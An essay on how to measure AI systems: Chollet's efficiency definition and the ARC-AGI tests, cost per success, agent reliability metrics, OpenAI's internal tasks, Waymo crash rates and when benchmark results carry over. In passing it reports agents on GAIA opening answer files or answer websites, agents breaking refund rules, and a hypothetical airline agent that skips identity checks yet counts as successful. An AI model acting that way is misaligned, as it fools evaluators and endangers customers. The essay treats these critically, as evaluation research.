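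## Should we measure how efficiently a system learns?

Ability tests and questionnaires describe a system as it is when tested. Two systems may get the same score even though one learned from a few examples and the other from billions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the software engineer François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

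### Skill can be bought

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it and can probably learn other things too. In 1973 AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, including planning and several kinds of learning, and it seemed that a machine would need all of them to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was much use beyond similar board games.

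Chollet says that developers can give a system skill in two ways, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it has met, along with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough practice data it could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with anything new. A real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

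Chollet does not object to measuring skill when people only want a system to do a known task well. His argument applies to systems that will have to handle situations their makers did not foresee.

### The definition, term by term

Chollet's formula gives a system a score on each task and averages the scores over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. Slightly simplified, one task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

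Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Skill is a standard the system has to reach, and it gets less credit if it reaches that standard only some of the time. The other three terms are based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Each is a fraction of the length of the "solution", the shortest program that does the task well enough.

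- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts practising. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- **Experience** is the relevant information in the practice material that is new to the system, added up step by step. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten steps, further steps add nothing to its total. A slow learner that needs 100 steps keeps accumulating experience until the end.
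- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that was perfect in practice.

Chollet illustrates the last term, generalization difficulty, with numbers on a line. In the practice examples, the right answer is "false" for −0.75 and "true" for 0.15. The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails in the test, where the right answer for −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. If the simplest rule had also worked in the test, the generalization difficulty would have been zero.

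Now suppose that three systems play a new card game equally well. A and B start with a fifth of the solution, and each practice game gives either of them new information worth 4% of it. A needs 20 games and B needs 100. C's programmers wrote the whole solution into it. With value and skill both set to 1, the scores are:

| System | Practice games | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
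|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's experience can exceed 1 because B has to encounter the same information several times to learn it. C scores zero despite its skill because nothing about the game was new to it.

As with Legg and Hutter's definition, nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions of intelligence may be valid in other contexts.

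### What he takes from human testing

Chollet retains much of psychometrics. He wants tests of broad abilities, with many tasks that are new to the test-taker and explicit standards for reliability, validity, standardization and freedom from bias. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise solve them and write the answers into a program.

He drops the detailed lists of human abilities, which psychologists still dispute and which may not suit machines. He also drops crystallized abilities, such as reading and vocabulary, because they come from past learning. Human testers can include a vocabulary subtest because people of the same age and country have had roughly similar chances to learn words, but a person and a language model have not.

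Unlike the supporters of universal psychometrics, Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is necessary. People are poor at most conceivable tasks, such as navigating in four dimensions, and he sees no way to choose which tasks a test should cover except by what matters to us. A fair comparison also requires people and AI systems to start with similar knowledge. He therefore bases his test on "Core Knowledge", a theory of what people know from birth about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

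### The first two ARC tests

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the answer for a new grid. The original version had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private, and allowed three attempts at each answer. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind.

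These tests hold experience with each puzzle constant by giving every test-taker the same few examples. They assume a level of prior knowledge without measuring it, and they do not measure generalization difficulty. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it can't show which of two successful systems learned more efficiently.

Chollet listed several of these weaknesses himself and conceded that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything else. He expected that they would, partly because people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict success at other tasks. That is a weak argument for machines, and it resembles the mistake about chess that he criticises. He did call his claims "highly speculative".

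In 2019, no machine-learning method could make meaningful progress on the puzzles. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Progress was also fast in the foundation's annual competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step then inspects and revises the answers. The entry ran for twelve hours on four graphics chips.

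Much cheaper systems score lower but may be more interesting by Chollet's definition. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles. Its experience is therefore easy to count, at about a thousand puzzles, while a leading language model's includes much of the internet. Vakde argues that systems of this kind are still far from solving ARC-AGI-1.

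However, a system can be cheap to run without learning efficiently. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report a score of 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle, using a program with no neural network. Part of the program's success comes from pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge that its makers built in. The foundation plots scores against cost per task and treats the relationship between them as a key measure of efficiency. But Chollet's formula is based on information, and he treats efficiency in computing, time and energy as separate kinds.

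### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to the definition. It consists of small turn-based games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

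ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the AI's number of actions with a human baseline on each level, then combines the levels and games. The ratio is squared to penalise trial and error, as The Decoder explains:

level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries, so a system can simulate thousands of moves in its own model of the game without lowering its score.

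The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. On a hard level that many people abandon, the median describes the more successful players rather than the typical one.

| Part of the definition | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Puzzles solved | Levels completed |
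| Experience of the task | Fixed at a few examples | Counted in actions |
| Prior knowledge | Assumed | Assumed |
| Generalization difficulty | Not measured | Not measured, though people's results guide the choice of games |

The number of actions is an imperfect measure of experience because it includes the actions needed to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes at least 40 moves to complete, and a person explores for 20 moves before completing it in 40, while an AI explores for only five before doing the same. The AI learned the rules with a quarter of the exploration, but its total of 45 actions is only 25% lower than the person's 60.

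### One model, two scores

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch, 7.78% in early July and 30.2% by the end of that month. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, a scaffold that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

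The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same conditions, but they are odd because the model forgets its thoughts after every move and has to rely on notes. A person working that way would probably learn slowly too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for the earlier GPT-5.6. That model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, when it got its low score on these games, so the score was clearly poor evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

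The choice of scaffold changes the ranking as well. These are results for three leading models in late 2026, with the standard scores from Faisal and the others from ARC Prize:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best score | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

More elaborate scaffolds can contribute even more to a score. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Such a result is weak evidence of how well the model itself learns, because the scaffold may include engineers' knowledge of how to tackle unfamiliar games, which counts as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition.

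ARC-AGI-3 seems to measure something that the older puzzles miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but far apart on ARC-AGI-3, at 72.4% and 2.6%. Scaffolds may explain some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

### What does a language model already know?

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more prior knowledge than ARC assumes should not take the test. Today's language models are trained on text about geometry, puzzles, computer games and programming, so this rule, strictly applied, would exclude nearly every model on the leaderboard. Nobody can measure how much of an ARC solution such a model contains before it starts the task, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task and searching the model for parts of it.

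The comparison between models and people is uneven, because knowing how to write a search program is relevant to almost any puzzle and language models have seen far more code than the average member of the public. The imbalance is smaller than it may appear, since most of what a model has read is irrelevant to an unfamiliar game and the formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. The human players were also adults, many of whom had presumably played computer games before.

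Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing systems whose training is known. They could train two systems with different learning methods on identical material and count how much practice each needs on new games. Chollet suggests a similar test in which developers train a system on one game and an independent examiner measures how quickly it learns unpublished variants with different rules. Such tests would compare learning methods well but would be hard to apply to commercial models, whose makers rarely disclose their training data.

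### Training for the format

Chollet's ideal test is one that nobody can practise for. Keeping puzzles private prevents developers from training on the exact questions, but the format is public, so they can write or generate any number of similar puzzles. Some models have used the right colours for ARC's numbered symbols without being told them, which suggests that their training data included ARC material. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two competitions.

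Practice of this kind can raise scores without making a system learn faster in general. It could also teach useful habits, such as testing one hypothesis at a time, which would help with other unfamiliar tasks. ARC scores alone can't distinguish these effects. The Decoder reports that one observer raised this doubt about a system, built by the company Poetiq, that guides a language model to write, run and correct a program for each ARC puzzle. It also reports Poetiq's reply that the solver is specialised but the broader system behind it is meant for general use.

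The best evidence would be the study Chollet called for in 2019, a statistical comparison between ARC scores and success at real tasks. If models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also need less practice to learn unfamiliar office software, for example, the gains are probably general. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization but not as proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It has responded to high scores by making new tests, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, should appear in early 2027.

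### Efficiency scores are noisy too

An efficiency score is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Suppose an AI typically takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10, and luck adds or removes two. Its score will vary between 21% and 31%. If it typically takes 200 actions on a level with a baseline of 100, adding or removing two actions changes the score only to between 24.5% and 25.5%.

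Errors in counting prior knowledge also matter most for the fastest learners. If a system seems to learn a game in five rounds but already had knowledge equivalent to another five rounds, its true efficiency is half the measured figure. For a system that needed 500 rounds, missing the same amount of prior knowledge changes the result by 1%.

The human baseline also contains error. It was originally set by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where one unlucky early choice could make that baseline impossible to match. The foundation has since adopted the median, which depends less on one person's luck. Any remaining error affects every AI system's score. If the baseline on a level is 12 when it should be 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 36% instead of 25% on every run.

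Squaring the ratio also rewards inconsistency. A system that always takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 25%. One that takes 10 actions half the time and 30 the other half also takes 20 on average, but its scores of 100% and 11% give it a mean score of 56%.

ARC Prize published Astra's scores without margins of error, and some of them look noisy. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 38.6% with medium. A little reasoning may really have hurt performance, or one of the runs may have been unlucky. Choosing the better of two runs also biases scores upward. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which their system scored below 80%, using another model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the higher score. Even if the second attempt were no better on average, a game with a true score of 70% and a standard deviation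 of 10 points would average about 76%.

Testers can reduce these errors by repeating each game from a fresh start and publishing the action counts. They can also add up the actions over many runs before dividing, which gives the consistent and inconsistent systems in the example the same score of 25%. Testers need to report a separate figure for levels that a system never finishes, because nobody knows how many actions it would have taken.

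## Is success at a stated purpose the more useful thing to measure?

Skill-acquisition efficiency matters most when nobody knows what a system will have to learn, but many buyers do know. An airline that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know how often it gets a refund right, whether it would get the same request right tomorrow, and how much each refund costs to process, regardless of how the agent acquired the skill.

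A test of this kind also needs less theory. The claim "The agent handled 80% of last month's refund requests correctly" doesn't rely on a construct such as reasoning ability. Hiring research also suggests that measures tied to the job are more useful, since job knowledge tests and structured interviews predict job performance better on average than intelligence tests do.

### What does a success cost?

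Suppose that system A costs $0.40 a try and succeeds 80% of the time, while system B costs $0.20 and succeeds 50% of the time. If the user can simply try again after a failure, a success takes 1.25 tries on average with A and two with B:

cost per success = cost per try / success rate

That is $0.50 for A and $0.40 for B, so B is cheaper even though it fails more than twice as often.

Failures usually cost something too, such as the time of an employee who has to correct a wrong refund. Including them gives

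cost per success = (cost per try + failure rate × cost of a failure) / success rate

If each failure costs $2, A's figure rises to $1.00 and B's to $2.40. B is the better buy only if a failure costs less than about 13 cents.

Someone also has to check for failures. If an employee spends a dollar's worth of time checking each result, and failures have no other cost, a success costs $1.75 with A and $2.40 with B. The price per try that providers advertise may be a small part of the total.

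All these sums assume that a second try at a task has the same chance of success as the first. Often it doesn't.

### Two agents with the same average

An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest would score about 80% on a single run of a benchmark, and so would an agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Always the same 80% of tasks | 80% chance on every task |
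|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on one try | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |

Researchers call the second row pass^5 and the third pass@5. A developer who reports only pass@5 can make an erratic agent look almost perfect.

Which agent is better depends on the job. If software can check each result, as it sometimes can with computer code, the erratic agent is better because it nearly always succeeds after enough tries. Retrying the predictable agent on a task it can't do wastes money. But if nobody checks the results, the predictable agent is easier to work with. The airline can learn which requests the agent gets wrong and send those to an employee. Real agents are usually a mixture, like the coding agent in *AgentLens* that was erratic on half of its test cases.

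### Twelve measures of operational reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure how dependably agents work, separately from how often they succeed. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and defined twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1.

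| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs use them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
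| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to 100% on successes and to 0% on failures |
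| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are minor |

Outcome consistency comes from the agent's success rate on each task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that correctly approves the same refund in three of five attempts scores 0.04 on that request. The predictable imaginary agent scores 1, and the erratic one scores 0.36. The robustness metrics are accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

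Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They leave out safety because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

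Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, though runs can still differ at that setting. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail 20% of the time. The agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and the researchers used GPT-4o to search the records for broken rules.

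### What did the Princeton team find?

The models became much more accurate over the two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

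Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the request. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent searching the web for GAIA can take a completely different approach when the wording changes.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so a model's confidence could roughly match its overall success rate without indicating which tasks it had failed. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were somewhat useful for identifying likely failures. Princeton University's published scores show that the ratings add little. The three most accurate agents succeeded on 79–80% of tasks and had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, on a scale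 where higher is better. An agent that reported 80% confidence after every task, and was right 80% of the time, would score 0.84.

The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was getting money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

### Did reliability really lag behind?

Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The widths of these ranges can't be compared directly, because a tenth of a point on the reliability scale is not equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy. Most agents were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left that part of the score little room to rise. The best agent fell short of a perfect reliability score by 0.13, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

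The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency would be 0.36 at an 80% chance and 0.81 at 95%. Agents that nearly always fail also get high scores. The least accurate of the 15 agents had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others.

Five runs per task is a small number for this metric. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. The first version of the paper made scores too low, because its formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

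Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have given quite different results. An AI judge assessed safety. They ran agents at temperature zero, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. The study does not cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether the newest models have closed the gap.

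Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. An unreliable agent can still be a good assistant if a person reviews its work, which is how coding assistants became popular. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be fine in that role but unacceptable when it works alone.

### How many trials does it take to rule out a rare failure?

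In *New Paper*, a summary of the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an agent would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate to work alone in high-stakes jobs. Showing that an agent is that accurate takes a great many trials.

If an agent fails at a rate q, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

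(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3 / n

| Claim | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 300 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000 |
| Fails less than 0.001% of the time | 300,000 |

At $0.40 a trial, the last of these tests would cost $120,000. A single failure also weakens the claim. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

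The trials have to be independent and typical of the job. If an agent passed all 26 τ-bench tasks five times, the 130 successes would be evidence of a failure rate below about 2% on those tasks only. As evidence about new requests, they are closer to 26 trials than to 130, and the failure rate could be as high as 11%. The count also has to start again whenever the provider changes the model.

Testing alone can't show that the most rare failures are rare enough. Aviation engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. Safety engineers therefore also study how a failure could happen and try to limit the damage if it does. Nobody yet knows how to do this well for language models, whose failures are harder to list in advance.

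### OpenAI's research tasks

Companies that use agents every day can measure them on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

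The results by type of task are more useful than an overall average to someone deciding what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average of the two would depend mostly on the mix of tasks people assigned. A team that gave agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see a success rate of 68%, and a team with the opposite mix 36%.

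For the same reason, the rise since March may not be due entirely to better agents. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably learn which ones agents do well. If they stopped delegating tasks that agents can't do, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Giving the March and October agents the same tasks would show how much of the rise comes from better agents.

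OpenAI also sells these agents and decides what counts as a success. The newsletter The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to have published the 25% figure.

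Success rates also leave out cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A manager would need the cost per success for each type of task to judge whether the money is well spent.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its safety record is probably the best example of measuring an AI system at a stated purpose. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated in September that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

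Chance has little effect on a figure based on so many miles. If crashes happen independently, the margin of error on 185 crashes is about 27 either way, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. Systematic error is a larger worry, because more miles would not remove it. Waymo's employees chose the comparison group and the type of crash to count, and any choice that made the cars look safer would have affected the results for all 271 million miles.

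*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas the records for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. People don't always call when a reasonable person would, so this method may count some Waymo crashes that would have gone unreported with a human driver.

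TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo had only about 64 such crashes over roughly 50 million miles, so by the same calculation the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The result does not contradict Waymo's 82%, which covers a different type of crash and many more miles. But the study is not completely independent, because its mileage figures came from Waymo.

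The reduction varies widely between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. For someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver in San Francisco, the 35% is more relevant than the 68% average, though it is based on fewer crashes.

The cars also drove on a different mix of roads from most people. A Chinese account of the study, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), reports that Waymo was not using freeways, where crashes are rarer, and that half of its crashes were on streets with a speed limit below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Low speeds make injuries less likely whoever is driving.

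Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so empty miles lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. If half the miles are empty, 1.28 crashes per million miles is about 2.6 per million miles with a passenger. That is still below 4.06, but the advantage shrinks to 37%. A city comparing ways to transport people might prefer the rate per mile with a passenger, though pedestrians have reason to care about every mile the cars drive.

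A good measure of success at one purpose may not be enough for a closely related one. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that a US insurers' association does not consider Waymo's crash rates enough to set premiums. Insurers also need to know how severe the crashes are, who caused them and what the repairs cost. If a driverless car crashed a third as often as a human-driven one but each crash cost three times as much, the insurer would pay out the same amount.

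### When does a result carry over?

People usually use test results to draw conclusions about more than the test. A law firm might reason that because a model did well on a legal benchmark, a research tool built from it will write good memos, and that lawyers will catch the few mistakes that remain. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that such a chain of reasoning can fail even if there is good evidence for every step.

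In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a second study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a tool that searches for its own sources. Both results are accurate, but neither study measured how often the tool overlooks a decisive court case. It does so in 20% of its searches, so a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

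Companies advertised that their legal research tools were free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. But Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds proposes checking whether two studies match in five respects: the system tested, the kind of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. In the law firm's case, almost none of these match. The benchmark tested a model without a search tool, on questions that came with their sources, and it counted right answers instead of sound memos.

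Even a perfect match is not enough. Suppose a low-scoring system makes 90 errors in a batch of memos, mostly invented citations, and a high-scoring one makes ten, mostly omissions that are hard to notice. Lawyers catch 86 of the 90 and four of the ten, or 90% overall. If that rate held for each system, nine errors would remain from the low scorer and one from the high scorer. In fact four and six remain, so the system with the better benchmark score produces worse finished work. The 90% average is correct, but it doesn't show that the lawyers' catch rate depended on the system.

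The firm can avoid most of this by running the tool on its own requests and judging the finished memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it. A firm that tests one tool and likes the results doesn't learn whether benchmark scores predict good memos. To learn that, it would have to test several tools with different benchmark scores on the same requests.

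Reynolds's argument is a strong reason to test systems on the job itself, but it is largely conceptual. It shows that inferences from benchmarks to practice can fail but doesn't establish how often they do, and some benchmarks may turn out to predict practical results well. The five checks also apply to the firm's own test. If the firm tests a tool on last spring's requests, it still has to assume that next spring's will be similar and that the provider won't have changed the model.

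### A job test is still a test

Measuring success at a purpose still has problems of reliability and validity. If the two systems at the start had each attempted only 50 tasks, the 95% range for the cost per success would be about $0.44 to $0.58 for A and $0.31 to $0.55 for B. The ranges overlap so much that the buyer could not be confident that B was cheaper.

Errors in the tasks or the marking can also change a score, regardless of how well the agent can do the work. Nearly half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, such as wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, almost every agent's predictability improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On GAIA, Princeton University found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many went straight to websites where people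 had posted them. A missing piece of software had also made the agents fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet.

Success can be hard to define even for a simple job. An airline's AI agent might rebook the right passenger on the right flight but skip the identity check. The customer is happy and the task counts as a success, but without that check, someone who guessed a booking number could have changed a stranger's ticket. If the airline measured only completed rebookings, it might choose the agent that skips the most checks.

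### Nobody can test every use

A company that buys an agent to handle refunds can test it on refunds. But people use general-purpose models for tax questions, recipes and their children's homework, and they can't run 300 trials of each. A company with 30 uses for a model would need 9,000 trials without a failure, 300 for each use, to show that the model fails less than 1% of the time at each, and another 9,000 when the model changed.

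General measures are most useful here. ADeLe's demand ratings, for example, predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks much better than chance, but not accurately enough to replace a test where mistakes would be serious. A buyer could use general scores to choose three or four candidates, then spend the testing budget on the uses where failure would do the most harm.

Testing can also continue after the purchase, since each refund is another trial if somebody checks whether it was right. The airline should check a random sample, because customers won't complain about refunds that were too generous.
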